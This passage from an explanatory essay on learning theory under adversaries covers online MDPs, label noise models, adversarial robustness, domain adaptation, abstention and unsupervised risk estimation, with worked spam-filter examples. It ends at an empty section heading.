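plus a smaller term, and that no learner can do much better. A finite VC dimension is therefore enough, even if the adversary picks each distribution after seeing all the earlier inputs and guesses. The dependence on σ is weak. For thresholds and 10,000 rounds, an adversary who can concentrate its inputs 1,000 times more tightly (σ of 0.001% instead of 1%) raises this bound by less than a quarter.

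Hedge works here too, if it runs on a finite list that stands in for the whole class. For thresholds, the list could contain a million evenly spaced values. Any other threshold disagrees with its neighbour on the list only about scores in a gap a millionth wide, and at σ = 0.01 the adversary will hit a given gap at most once on average in 10,000 rounds. But the best threshold isn't known until the end, so the proof has to cover all the gaps at once. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the adversary's inputs almost certainly lie within a larger collection of independent uniform draws, roughly 1/σ for each round. If no gap contains many of these draws, no gap can contain many of the adversary's inputs.

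Whether real opponents are smoothed depends on the application. A sensor adds noise, so an opponent who tampers with the scene it measures can't control the reading exactly. But a spammer controls every character of an email and can send the same text twice. Even ordinary mail is far from uniform over strings of characters, because nearly all such strings are gibberish. Allowing for it would require a small σ, which may make the bound useless.

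### When actions change what comes next

In the problems so far, regret compares the learner with other rules on the same emails. It doesn't account for the different emails that another rule might have led to. Similarly, a shopkeeper who orders too little stock today has less to sell tomorrow.

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The learner's regret is now the total reward the best fixed policy would have earned in the states it would have reached, minus the learner's total. An adversary could control the rewards or the transitions.

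A learner can still keep its regret low when the adversary controls only the rewards. In *Online Markov Decision Processes* (2009), Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour describe a shop whose manager can model demand but faces prices and storage costs that change arbitrarily. If the shop has 20 possible stock levels and 10 possible order sizes, there are 10^20 policies. Hedge's regret bound would be tolerable because it depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only 46, but no computer can store 10^20 weights. Even-Dar and colleagues instead run a separate copy of a Hedge-like algorithm in each state (here, each stock level), and each copy chooses among only 10 order sizes. They assume that the learner knows the transitions and sees all past rewards, and that the effects of old decisions fade at a known rate. Regret then grows as √T and does not depend on the number of states. Later algorithms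 also achieve square-root regret when the learner has to discover the transitions, as long as these stay fixed.

Adversarial transitions are much harder. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove this with a construction like a combination lock. Imagine 30 dials with two settings each. An agent sets them one after another and gets a reward only if it sets all 30 correctly, after which a new episode begins with the same secret combination. If a wrong setting led to a recognizable state, the agent could solve the lock one dial at a time. But each dial leads to one of two states, and the adversary randomly swaps their meanings in every episode, so the states give no clue. A fixed policy that contains the combination succeeds every time, while the agent has to search through 2^30 combinations, about a billion. In general, with H steps in an episode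 and K episodes, the regret is at least of the order of

min(√(2^H × K), K)

The agent therefore does little better than failing every time until the number of episodes approaches 2^H.

Better feedback removes part of the problem. If the agent could see after each episode how every combination would have done, Hedge's bound for a billion combinations would be only 322 over 10,000 episodes. A related result holds for Markov games, which are MDPs where another player's actions also affect the transitions and rewards. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) show that if the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, the learner can achieve regret of order √K over K episodes against policies that look only at the current state. However, they also prove that achieving regret that grows more slowly than K is computationally hard, even if the learner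 knows the whole game and the opponent draws its policy at random from a small known set and reveals it afterwards.

A learner can handle adversarial transitions if the adversary is suitably limited. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, obtain regret of order √T when the effect of the past fades quickly enough under any transitions the adversary picks. Their algorithm is efficient if the list of policies is short and the learner can calculate what each would have earned. In the lock example, the effect of the past doesn't fade, because one wrong dial spoils the rest of the episode, and the list of policies is long, because there are a billion combinations.

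Another limit is on where the adversary can act. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, let it control the transitions at Λ steps of each episode, such as one vulnerable router on a network path, and the losses everywhere. When those steps are consecutive and the learner knows which they are, the regret is at most about

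H × √(K × (SA)^(Λ+1))

for S states and A actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, each extra adversarial step multiplies the bound by about six, and ten such steps multiply it by about 100 million. Earlier work limited the total amount of change instead, and its guarantees fail if even one step in each episode can change completely. Schlisselberg and colleagues can also handle steps whose positions the learner doesn't know, but the regret then grows as K^(2/3).

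The designer can also set a weaker target, the minimax value of the game, which is the most that anyone can guarantee against every opponent. Liu and colleagues give the example of an opponent at rock-paper-scissors who plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second. Over 10,000 games, always playing paper wins 5,000 and draws the rest. A player who chooses all three moves equally often breaks even on average. Breaking even is the minimax value, so this player has zero regret against it, even though always playing paper would have put them 5,000 wins ahead.

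Tian and colleagues show that a learner who can't see its opponent's actions can still achieve regret of order K^(2/3) against the minimax value. An intermediate benchmark is the best result a player could guarantee against only the strategies the opponent used. In the example, a player who knew that these were rock and paper could play paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third, for an expected gain of 3,333. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm with regret of order √K against this benchmark for any opponent. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, so for now the result mainly establishes how much data the problem requires.

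### Mistakes that can't be undone

The shopkeeper recovers from a bad order once the stock sells. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes the simplest case with no recovery. One action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 in every later round, the other leads to a state that gives 0 forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. However it chooses, it has at least a 50% chance of being wrong in one of the two possible arrangements, so in that arrangement it expects to lose at least half the available reward. More rounds don't help, because the agent chooses only once. Researchers usually exclude this case by assuming that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent starts afresh after each episode.

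Even without such traps, low average regret is a poor goal when a single error can be disastrous. Suppose each of an agent's 10,000 decisions has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in any one decision, but its chance of avoiding it in all of them is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore score an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. They also let the agent ask a mentor, who demonstrates an action for the current input. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The agent should also need the mentor less and less often.

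The agent can learn about new inputs from the mentor's answers only if inputs are related in some way. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that using the mentor's action for a similar input raises the risk of catastrophe by at most a fixed number L times the distance between the two inputs. This assumption is not enough. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each of 10,000 equal sections. With L = 1, the wrong action can carry a risk of up to 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that faces a million random inputs and asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, where it acts wrongly about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below one in 50,000, while the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of rounds in which the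 agent asks a question falls to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or with finite VC dimension when the inputs are smoothed. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues runs Hedge on a finite list of policies and queries the mentor at random intervals to update the weights. It also queries the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every input where the mentor has demonstrated the action Hedge proposes. Hedge limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits how dangerous each disagreement can be. As the number of rounds grows, both the regret and the share of rounds with a query go to zero.

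The regret and the fraction of rounds with questions can go to zero very slowly. For inputs with n numerical features, the regret bound shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), apart from constants and logarithms, and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With one feature and a million rounds, these expressions give a regret of 0.01 and questions in 10% of rounds. With ten features they give 0.52 and 72%, which is of little use for safety. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, just as Hedge's is relative to its list of rules, so it is worthless if the mentor is careless.

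Plaut reports that he and his co-authors have since extended the approach to MDPs without restarts. Given local generalization and the usual limits on the class of policies, both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of rounds, even if some actions are irreversible. The algorithm has to measure exactly how similar two states are, which Plaut calls unrealistic. Experiments support that doubt. In the video game CoinRun, agents were trained with a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents ran past it to the wall. Several sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random, though a simple check of the agent's confidence in its next action was among the best methods.

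For cases where no mentor is available, Plaut describes a 2026 result with Liaw about an agent that can decline to act and take a safe option that earns nothing. The agent starts by acting in situations like those in its training and gradually tries less familiar ones, avoiding those where acting has gone badly. Its regret against the best possible policy grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This guarantee requires that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar, and that the situations are drawn independently from one distribution. An adversary who could choose the situations and their order would violate the second condition.

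## Which parts of a classification problem can be left to an adversary?

Most classifiers learn from one batch of labelled examples and then judge new ones, so they don't face an opponent who picks each input in response to the last guess. In this setting, an adversary can control a good deal without making learning pointless. A guarantee can fail because the data don't contain enough information to identify a good classifier, however long a computer works on them, or because the information is there but extracting it would take an impractical amount of computation.

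### Training labels

Linear classifiers show the difference. A linear spam filter gives each feature of an email a weight, adds up the weights of the features present, and predicts spam if the total passes a threshold. If some linear filter fits every training label, linear programming, a standard method, finds one quickly, even with thousands of features. Now suppose the emails are still independent draws from one distribution, but some of their labels are wrong.

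The mildest case is random noise, where each label flips independently with the same probability η, below one half. (This η is unrelated to the step size in Hedge.) The output of a filter with true error e differs from a fraction η + (1 − 2η)e of the noisy labels. At η = 10%, a perfect filter appears to have an error of 10%, and a filter that is wrong on 5% of mail appears to have an error of 14%. The noise shrinks the differences between filters but keeps their order, so ERM still works but needs more data. Fast algorithms for learning linear filters under this noise have existed since the 1990s.

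Massart noise lets the flip probability vary from email to email, as long as it never exceeds η. Equivalently, an adversary gets control of each label independently with probability η, and may leave it alone. Imperfect filters can now rank differently by apparent error than by true error. If η is 20%, a mistake on an email with the full noise raises the apparent error by only 0.6 times as much as a mistake on a noiseless email. A filter that is wrong on 6% of mail, all of it with the full noise, therefore has a lower apparent error than one that is wrong on 4%, all of it noiseless. The true rule still has the lowest apparent error, because the correct label is still the more likely one on every email. With enough data and unlimited computing time, ERM gets as close to the true rule as the designer likes.

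The difficulty is computing time. For decades, nobody had a fast algorithm that guaranteed an error of at most 49% with 1% Massart noise, even for simple rules such as "spam if it contains any of these words". Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos gave one for all linear rules in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019). Its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and its error on the noisy labels is at most η plus any small margin the designer chooses.

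Earlier methods replaced the count of mistakes with a smooth bowl-shaped function whose lowest point a computer can find easily. With random noise the designer can correct this function for the flips, because their expected effect is the same everywhere. With Massart noise it isn't, and Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that no such function works over all the mail at once. Their algorithm uses one in stages:

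1. Minimize the function to get a dividing line between spam and legitimate mail.
2. Find a distance from the line beyond which the error is at most η plus the margin. They prove that a reasonable share of the mail always lies beyond some such distance.
3. Classify that mail by the line, set it aside, and repeat on the rest.

The algorithm produces a list of linear filters, each of which classifies some of the mail. Its guaranteed error can be far from the best possible. If newsletters are 5% of the mail and the adversary flips 20% of their labels and no others, the true rule disagrees with only 1% of all labels, but the algorithm guarantees only 20% error. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that using a different bowl-shaped function in the same scheme wouldn't help much. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) adds a hardness result for the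 broad family of algorithms that use data only through estimated averages. The designer can get closer to the best error by assuming more about the inputs. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) describes a series of polynomial-time algorithms for inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

In agnostic learning, the adversary may choose which labels to corrupt, up to a share η of them. The data still contain enough information to limit the damage. The true rule disagrees with at most a share η of the labels, and ERM finds a filter that disagrees with about as few, so the two disagree on at most about 2η of the mail. If 5% of labels are corrupted, the true error is at most about 10%. But no fast algorithm can come close to this for linear filters in general. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite proofs that doing even slightly better than a coin toss is computationally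 intractable. These proofs concern the worst inputs as well as the worst labels, which is why designers often train linear filters on imperfect labels without trouble.

### Whole training examples

An adversary who can also change the emails does more harm. Caramanis and Mannor, in *Learning in the Limit with Adversarial Disturbances*, isolate the effect by giving the learner unlimited data. In their example, scores are spread evenly between −5 and 5, and the true threshold is either 0 or 1. The two thresholds give different labels only to scores between 0 and 1, which are 10% of the data. If the adversary can flip fewer than 5% of the labels, most labels in that range stay correct and the learner makes no errors.

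Suppose the adversary can corrupt 10% of the data, the true threshold is 0, and every label in the disputed region between 0 and 1 comes out wrong. If the adversary can only flip labels, the learner knows that the region holds 10% of the data. Its best strategy is to choose between the two thresholds with a fair coin, for an expected error of 5%. If the adversary can also move examples, the learner can't be sure of the region's true share, which might be up to 20% if the true threshold is 1 but no more than 10% if it is 0. The learner guards against the larger possible loss by choosing 1 with probability two-thirds, and its expected error rises to 6.7%. Over all problems, Caramanis and Mannor find that either kind of adversary can cause an error of up to twice the share it controls.

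In the malicious noise model, the adversary doesn't choose which examples to corrupt. Each training example falls into its hands with probability ε, the contamination fraction, and it can then replace both the email and the label. Michael Kearns and Ming Li found the limit of what a learner can tolerate here. Suppose two candidate rules disagree about one kind of email, which makes up a share p of honest mail. The adversary fills every slot it controls with emails of that kind, wrongly labelled. Wrong labels for them are then a share ε of the training data, and right labels a share (1 − ε)p. If these are equal, both rules would produce exactly the same data, and the learner can only guess. This happens when

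p = ε / (1 − ε)

To reach an error of p, the designer needs ε, the share of examples the adversary controls, to be below p/(1 + p). When ε is 5%, no learner can guarantee an error below 5.3% with better than even odds, however much data it has. This limit doesn't apply under Massart noise at the same 5%, where the adversary controls a random 5% of the labels but can't change the emails attached to them.

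### Small changes to test inputs

Now let the training data be honest, and let the adversary alter each new email before the filter judges it. Write U(x) for the set of messages into which a spammer could turn email x, for example by changing up to three characters. The robust risk of a filter h is the share of emails for which at least one permitted change produces an error:

robust risk of h = the probability that h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x), when (x, y) comes from P

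If the filter's score threshold is 0.5 and a spammer can shift the score by 0.05, every email that scores between 0.45 and 0.55 counts as an error, as does every email the filter misclassifies without the shift.

Robust ERM picks the filter in the class with the lowest robust error on the training emails. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that it can fail even when the class has VC dimension 1 and contains a perfectly robust filter, although in ordinary learning ERM succeeds whenever the VC dimension is finite. Every other proper learner, meaning one that always returns a member of the class, can also fail under these conditions.

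One version of their construction uses 300 spam emails, each with many disguises of its own. Each filter in the class catches every disguise of 200 emails and misses exactly one disguise of each of the other 100, which are its weak spots. There is one filter for each way of choosing the 100, and no two filters miss the same disguise. The adversary sends only 200 of the 300 emails, so the filter whose weak spots are the 100 unused emails is perfectly robust. The learner sees 100 training emails and has to return a filter from the class. It can choose one with no weak spots among the emails it has seen, but it can't tell which of the rest are in use, and at least half of them are. On average, at least 50 of the filter's weak spots are therefore among the 200 emails in use, which gives a robust error of at least 25%. Larger versions of the construction give the same result for larger training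 sets.

The remedy is a majority vote of any three filters in the class. At most one of them misses any given disguise, so the vote catches every disguise, though the voting filter is not in the class. Montasser and colleagues generalize this by training filters on small subsets of the data and combining them until the vote is right on every permitted change to every training email. Their method works for any class of finite VC dimension and any U. The number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, although it grows much more slowly for linear filters.

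A finite VC dimension is not always necessary, but the exceptions show that a relative guarantee may be of little use. If the spammer can turn any email into any other, a filter can be robust only if it gives every email the same label. The learner then has only two filters to choose between, which is easy, but neither can separate spam from other email.

Robust risk as defined above compares the filter's output on the altered email with the label of the original. That works when a spammer writes "j4ckp0t" for "jackpot", but some changes alter whether the email is spam. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the output with the true label of the altered email. Under this definition the true rule always has zero robust risk, but the learner may have no information about the altered emails.

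Suppose that in all ordinary mail, links and mentions of money occur together, and that spam is either "anything with a link" or "anything that mentions money". The two rules agree on every ordinary email, so a learner can return either one without making errors on ordinary mail. If the adversary removes the link and leaves the mention of money, the rules disagree. Whatever filter the learner returns, its robust risk is at least 50% under one of the two rules, and more data from the same source doesn't help. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that if the distribution of inputs can be anything and the adversary can change one yes-or-no feature, no class of rules is robustly learnable from a polynomial number of examples, except trivial classes that contain a single rule or two rules that disagree about every input.

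This is compatible with the positive result of Montasser and colleagues, which only requires the learner to come close to the best robust risk in the class. In the link-and-money example, if robust risk uses the original labels, both rules have a robust risk of 100%, because one change always reverses their output. A learner with a robust risk of 100% therefore meets the standard. Anyone who claims that a spam filter is robust has to state whose label counts after the change and how well the best filter in the class does.

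Assuming more about the inputs helps here as well. Gourdeau and colleagues consider rules of the form "spam if all of these features are present", with every feature present or absent at random. These rules are robustly learnable if the number of features the adversary can change grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of features. Long rules are hard to learn robustly against a stronger adversary. A rule that requires 40 features applies to about one random email in a trillion, so the training data will almost certainly contain no spam. Yet about half of all emails have at least 20 of those features, and an adversary who can add 20 more can turn any of these emails into spam. The learner can also identify a rule of this form exactly if it can write altered emails and ask a person to label them.

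### The whole test distribution

The mail that a filter meets may also differ from the training mail by more than a few characters. A common assumption is covariate shift, under which the mix of emails can change but any given email keeps its label. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study three assumptions for a learner that has labelled training emails and unlabelled emails from the new distribution:

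- The two sets of emails look similar.
- Some filter in the class has a low error on both.
- Covariate shift holds.

They prove that covariate shift isn't enough if either of the other two assumptions is missing. Similarity is needed because all the training mail might come from people in the address book and all the new mail from strangers. The training labels are then compatible with the strangers' mail being all spam or all legitimate, so any filter has an error of at least 50% in one of the two cases.

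The learner also needs a filter that does well on both the training emails and the new ones. Suppose that training scores are all even thousandths (0.000, 0.002 and so on) and new scores are all odd thousandths. Training emails that score above 0.5 are spam and the rest are legitimate. Any threshold splits the two sets of scores in almost the same proportions. But no score appears in both sets, so covariate shift allows the odd scores to follow the same pattern as the even ones or exactly the opposite pattern. If they follow the opposite pattern, no threshold does well on both sets, and the learner can't discover this because the unlabelled emails look the same either way.

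A bound that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out combines these conditions:

error on new mail ≤ error on old mail + D + λ

D measures how dissimilar the old and new mail are. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of filters in the class, between the share of old mail and the share of new mail on which the two filters disagree. λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, of any single filter in the class. If the terms are 2%, 3% and 1%, the new error is at most 6%. The designer can estimate a measure like D from unlabelled emails, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains, but λ depends on the labels of the new mail, so the designer has to assume it is small.

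Reweighting, a popular correction, relies on the same kind of assumption. If strangers send 10% of the training mail and 90% of the new mail, reweighting multiplies the weight of each training email from a stranger by nine and divides the weight of every other email by nine. Suppose the strangers' training emails are all spam, mail from everyone else is always legitimate, and the class contains only two filters, "all spam" and "all legitimate". ERM picks "all legitimate" without reweighting and "all spam" with it. If the new strangers are also spammers, reweighting cuts the error from 90% to 10%. If they are clients at the owner's new job, it raises the error from 0 to 100%. Ben David and colleagues prove that such pairs of tasks exist where the training inputs don't show which task the learner has been given.

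Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even with strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This can happen even for a small class that contains the true rule. In some settings, though, most of these examples can be unlabelled emails from the new distribution, which are usually much easier to collect than labelled ones.

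### Declining to answer

The learner can tolerate arbitrary test inputs if it may abstain on some of them and can examine the unlabelled test emails as a batch. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Beyond Perturbations* why it needs both. Without abstention, it has to guess on emails unlike anything in its training data. If it sees emails only one at a time, an adversary can find one that the filter gets wrong and send it a thousand times. Each copy looks ordinary on its own, so the filter needs the batch to notice the suspicious repetition.

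The Rejectron algorithm assumes that the training labels are correct and that the true rule is fixed and belongs to a known class of VC dimension d.

1. Train a filter h on the labelled emails by ERM.
2. Search the class for another filter that agrees with h on every training email but disagrees with it on more than a share τ of the test batch, leaving out emails already rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every email on which the two disagree and return to step 2. If there is none, use h on whatever remains.

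After the rejections, h is wrong on at most a share τ of the batch. Otherwise, the true rule would be a filter of the kind step 2 looks for, and the search would have found one. The algorithm also never rejects a training email, so by an argument like the one for ERM, it rarely rejects new emails from the same source. Each round rejects more than a share τ of the batch, so there are at most 1/τ rounds.

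With n training emails and n test emails, both the error rate and the rate of false rejections are at most

τ = √[(2d/n) × log₂(2n)] + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For the straight-line filters with d = 3, this gives 9.3% with 10,000 emails of each kind and 1.1% with a million, at 99% confidence. The adversary may choose the test emails after inspecting h. It may even add training emails, provided that their labels are correct. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the dependence on √(d/n) is unavoidable, so halving the error takes about four times the data. When training and test emails come from one distribution and the true rule is in the class, about twice the data is enough.

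The filter may reject much of the mail even if its rate of false rejections is low. If the adversary alters 20% of the batch, the filter may reject up to 20% plus τ, and if the adversary alters everything, the filter may reject everything. This is tolerable only if somebody can deal with the rejected emails. The guarantee also weakens when labels are noisy. If the best rule in the class has an error of η on both the old and the new data, no learner can keep the combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. Ignoring constants, 1% noise leads to a combined rate of 10%.

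Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capitals. A variant of Rejectron that uses no labels rejected mostly capitals and was highly accurate on the letters it kept. It also did well when the test set contained many copies of letters that the classifier got wrong. These are simple, controlled tests, but they suggest that the idea doesn't depend on impractically large samples.

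Seeing the test emails in advance also helps against small changes, and the learner doesn't have to abstain. In *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021), the adversary may alter the training inputs as well as the test inputs. For each altered email, the learner looks for a filter that gives the same label to every original it could have come from. For training emails, that label must be the correct one. Such a filter gives the altered email and its original the same label, even though the learner never sees the original.

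### Testing an assumption before relying on it

Rejectron declines to classify individual emails. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learner either returns a filter with low error on the new distribution or rejects the whole test sample. The learner has to accept when the new emails come from the training distribution, since otherwise it could satisfy the definition by rejecting everything.

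Thresholds give a simple example. Suppose the highest-scoring legitimate email in the training data scores 0.48 and the lowest-scoring spam scores 0.52. If the true rule is a threshold, it lies between these scores, so any threshold the learner picks in that gap can misclassify only emails that score in the gap. If 2% of the new emails do, the error is at most 2% and the learner can accept. If 30% do, it should reject. This test needs no labels from the new mail, and it works however the new scores arose. It can't detect a change in the meaning of "spam", because the unlabelled emails would look the same. With thousands of features, finding where the rules that fit the training data disagree can also take far more computation than comparing two scores.

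Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan had earlier proposed testable learning for a single distribution with arbitrary labels. Linear filters are easier to learn if the inputs follow a multidimensional bell curve, but a designer who assumes this may get a bad filter without knowing it. A testable learner checks the inputs for the properties of the bell curve that its proof uses. If they pass, the filter is nearly the best in its class, even if the inputs don't follow a bell curve in other respects. The designer no longer has to trust the assumption, but may get no filter if the inputs fail the check.

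### Data values

The adversary can even set all the data if the designer controls, or at least knows, how the sample was drawn. Justin Chen, Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant study this setting in *Worst-Case Analysis for Randomly Collected Data* (2020). The values in a population are fixed and can be anything within a known range, and the learner sees a random subset of them, chosen with known probabilities. Chen and coauthors judge an estimate by its average error over the random sampling, for the worst possible values.

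Suppose the designer wants to know how many of 10,000 emails are spam but can only have 400 checked by hand. If the 400 are a simple random sample, the standard error of the estimated spam share is at most 2.5 percentage points, even if an adversary wrote all 10,000 emails, as long as it did so before the draw. The bound holds because the sample is chosen at random, and random choice protects Hedge too.

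Uneven sampling can also be corrected if each email's chance of being checked is known. Suppose checkers see each flagged email with probability 50% and each unflagged one with probability 2%. If 800 of 1,000 flagged emails and 180 of 9,000 unflagged ones are spam, about 59% of the checked emails will be spam, although the true share is 9.8%. Counting each checked flagged email twice and each checked unflagged one 50 times gives an estimate that is right on average, with a standard error of about one point. The method fails for emails that have no chance of being checked, so if nobody checks mail from one sender, the sample can't be used to estimate that sender's share of spam.

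The table lists what the designer keeps for each facet in exchange for leaving it to the adversary.

| What the adversary controls | What the designer still assumes | What a learner can guarantee | Where it becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each training label with probability η (Massart noise) | Honest inputs and a true linear rule | Error of η plus a small margin, in polynomial time | Hardness results suggest that fast algorithms can't do much better for arbitrary inputs |
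| Any share η of training labels | Honest inputs and a true rule in a class of finite VC dimension | True error of about 2η, given unlimited computing time | For linear rules and arbitrary inputs, no fast algorithm reliably beats a coin toss |
| A random share ε of whole training examples | The other examples are honest | At best, an error near ε/(1 − ε) | Any lower error, even with unlimited data |
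| Small changes to test inputs | Honest training data, finite VC dimension, and original labels that still count | Robust risk close to the best in the class | Matching the true labels of altered inputs, if the distribution can be anything |
| All test inputs | Correct training labels, a fixed true rule in a known class, a batch of unlabelled test inputs, and permission to abstain | Few errors and few false rejections | Answering every input, or judging each one without seeing the batch |
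| All data values | A known range and known sampling probabilities | A low average error for estimates such as a mean | Values that have no chance of entering the sample |

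## What is partial specification, and why can it be brittle?

Partial specification usually means listing the few properties of the environment that a designer would vouch for and leaving everything else to the adversary. A designer can instead start by choosing what to leave to the adversary, such as the training labels, and then ask what else has to hold. Partial specification can be brittle because its guarantee may be worthless in an environment that lacks one of the listed properties.

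### Moment conditions in economics

Economists were the first to develop partial specification, because nobody has a believable model of an entire economy. A fully specified model gives a probability to every possible set of observations, so the analyst can use maximum likelihood, which means picking the parameter values that make the actual observations most probable. But a mistake anywhere in the model, such as in the assumed shape of the random noise, can then distort the one number the analyst wanted.

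In 1949, Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin published a way to estimate one equation from a system of economic equations without specifying the others. Denis Sargan worked on a related method, instrumental variables, in the late 1950s, and Lars Peter Hansen published a general theory of such methods in 1982. These methods rely on moment conditions. A moment is an average, such as the mean of a variable or of the product of two variables, and a moment condition is an equation that certain moments must satisfy.

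Suppose a fish market wants to know how many fewer boxes it sells when the price rises by £1. Comparing expensive days with cheap ones is misleading, because a holiday raises both demand and price. Storms give a better comparison because they raise the price by keeping boats in harbour. The moment condition is that, at any given price, people want as much fish on average on stormy days as on calm ones. If the market sells 100 boxes at £5 on an average calm day and 80 boxes at £7 on an average stormy day, it sells 10 fewer boxes for each extra pound. This calculation assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, but nothing about how traders set prices or how the other influences on demand vary from day to day, so an adversary could choose both.

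But if customers also stay at home in bad weather and buy six fewer boxes at any price, the price accounts for only 14 of the 20 missing boxes, and the true figure is 7 boxes per pound. The sales records look the same in both cases. If an analyst has a second source of price changes, such as a tax on boat fuel, they can check whether both sources give the same answer. Sargan and Hansen devised tests based on this comparison, but the tests can't detect a flaw that distorts every source in the same way.

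In 2016, Steinhardt and other AI safety researchers suggested that machine learning could borrow this approach to handle distribution shift, where the data met in use differ from the training data. They noted that unlabelled data cannot be used to test the covariate shift assumption, but can provide evidence about some other assumptions. They also doubted whether partial specification could handle more than simple problems or give more than cautious predictions.

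### Estimating error without labels

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, apply the economists' idea to the practical problem of estimating how often a trained spam filter is wrong in a new mailbox, where the mail may look quite different and nobody has labelled any of it. With no assumptions, the unlabelled emails are compatible with every possible labelling, so the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

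The main assumption is that each input splits into three parts, called views, that are independent given the label. For an email, the views might be the wording, the sender's history and the attachments. Among spam emails, knowing the wording must not help predict the sender's history or the attachments, and the same must hold among legitimate emails. Across all mail, the views can still be closely related, because each depends on whether the email is spam. The adversary may choose how spam is worded, how common it is, and how much the new mail differs from the old.

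They also assume that the loss separates into a term for each view:

loss(θ; x, y) = A(x) − f₁(x₁, y) − f₂(x₂, y) − f₃(x₃, y)

Here f₁(x₁, y) is the score that the model gives label y from the first view alone. The log loss, a common loss for neural networks, has this form if three networks each score the labels from one view and the model adds their scores. The term A(x) doesn't involve the label, so the designer can average it over unlabelled emails.

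The scores for the correct labels are harder to average, because nobody knows which labels are correct. Steinhardt and Liang define a conditional risk matrix for each view. With k possible labels, the matrix M₁ is a k-by-k table, and its entry M₁(i, j) is the average score that the first view gives to label i when the true label is j. If a view simply gives 1 to the label it predicts and 0 to the rest, the table records how often it mistakes each label for each other one. Writing π_j for the share of inputs with label j, the risk is

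R(θ) = average of A(x) − Σ_j π_j × [M₁(j, j) + M₂(j, j) + M₃(j, j)]

Independence makes it possible to find these tables without labels. Within a class, the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. For any three labels a, b and c,

average of f₁(x₁, a) × f₂(x₂, b) × f₃(x₃, c) = Σ_j π_j × M₁(a, j) × M₂(b, j) × M₃(c, j)

Calculating the left side takes only unlabelled emails, and everything on the right is unknown. With ten labels there are 1,000 equations of this kind, plus similar ones for single views and pairs. The 309 unknowns are 300 table entries and nine class shares (the tenth follows from the others).

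To solve the equations, the algorithm arranges the left sides in a cube of numbers. If the assumption holds, the cube is a sum of k simpler cubes, one for each class, and each simpler cube is the product of three lists of k numbers. Finding these simpler cubes is called tensor decomposition. With only two views, the designer has a table instead of a cube, and many sums produce the same table. With three views, the solution is unique as long as each view gives sufficiently different scores to different classes.

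The solution doesn't show which name belongs to which class. Steinhardt and Liang imagine a model that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1 and is then used in a place where people have swapped the two names. The images are the same, so the unlabelled data can't reveal the change. Their algorithm assigns the names in whichever way gives the lowest risk. The resulting risk estimate is correct if the model's scores fit the true names better than any rearrangement, and too low otherwise.

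To recover the tables and class shares to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm needs

m = poly(k, 1/π_min, 1/λ, τ) × log(2/δ) / ε²

unlabelled examples, where "poly" stands for some polynomial. The number of features in an email and the number of parameters in the model don't appear. In practice, m seems to grow roughly as the cube of k. τ measures the size of the scores, and π_min is the share of the rarest class, which matters because the algorithm has to wait for examples of it.

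λ is the smallest singular value of the three tables, and it measures how well the least informative view tells the classes apart. For two labels and a view that predicts each correctly with probability p, its table contributes 2p − 1. That is 0.8 for a view with 90% accuracy, 0.1 at 55%, and zero for a coin toss. At zero the bound becomes infinite, as it should, since three views that have nothing to do with the label can't reveal how often a model gets it right.

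### Three filters and no answer key

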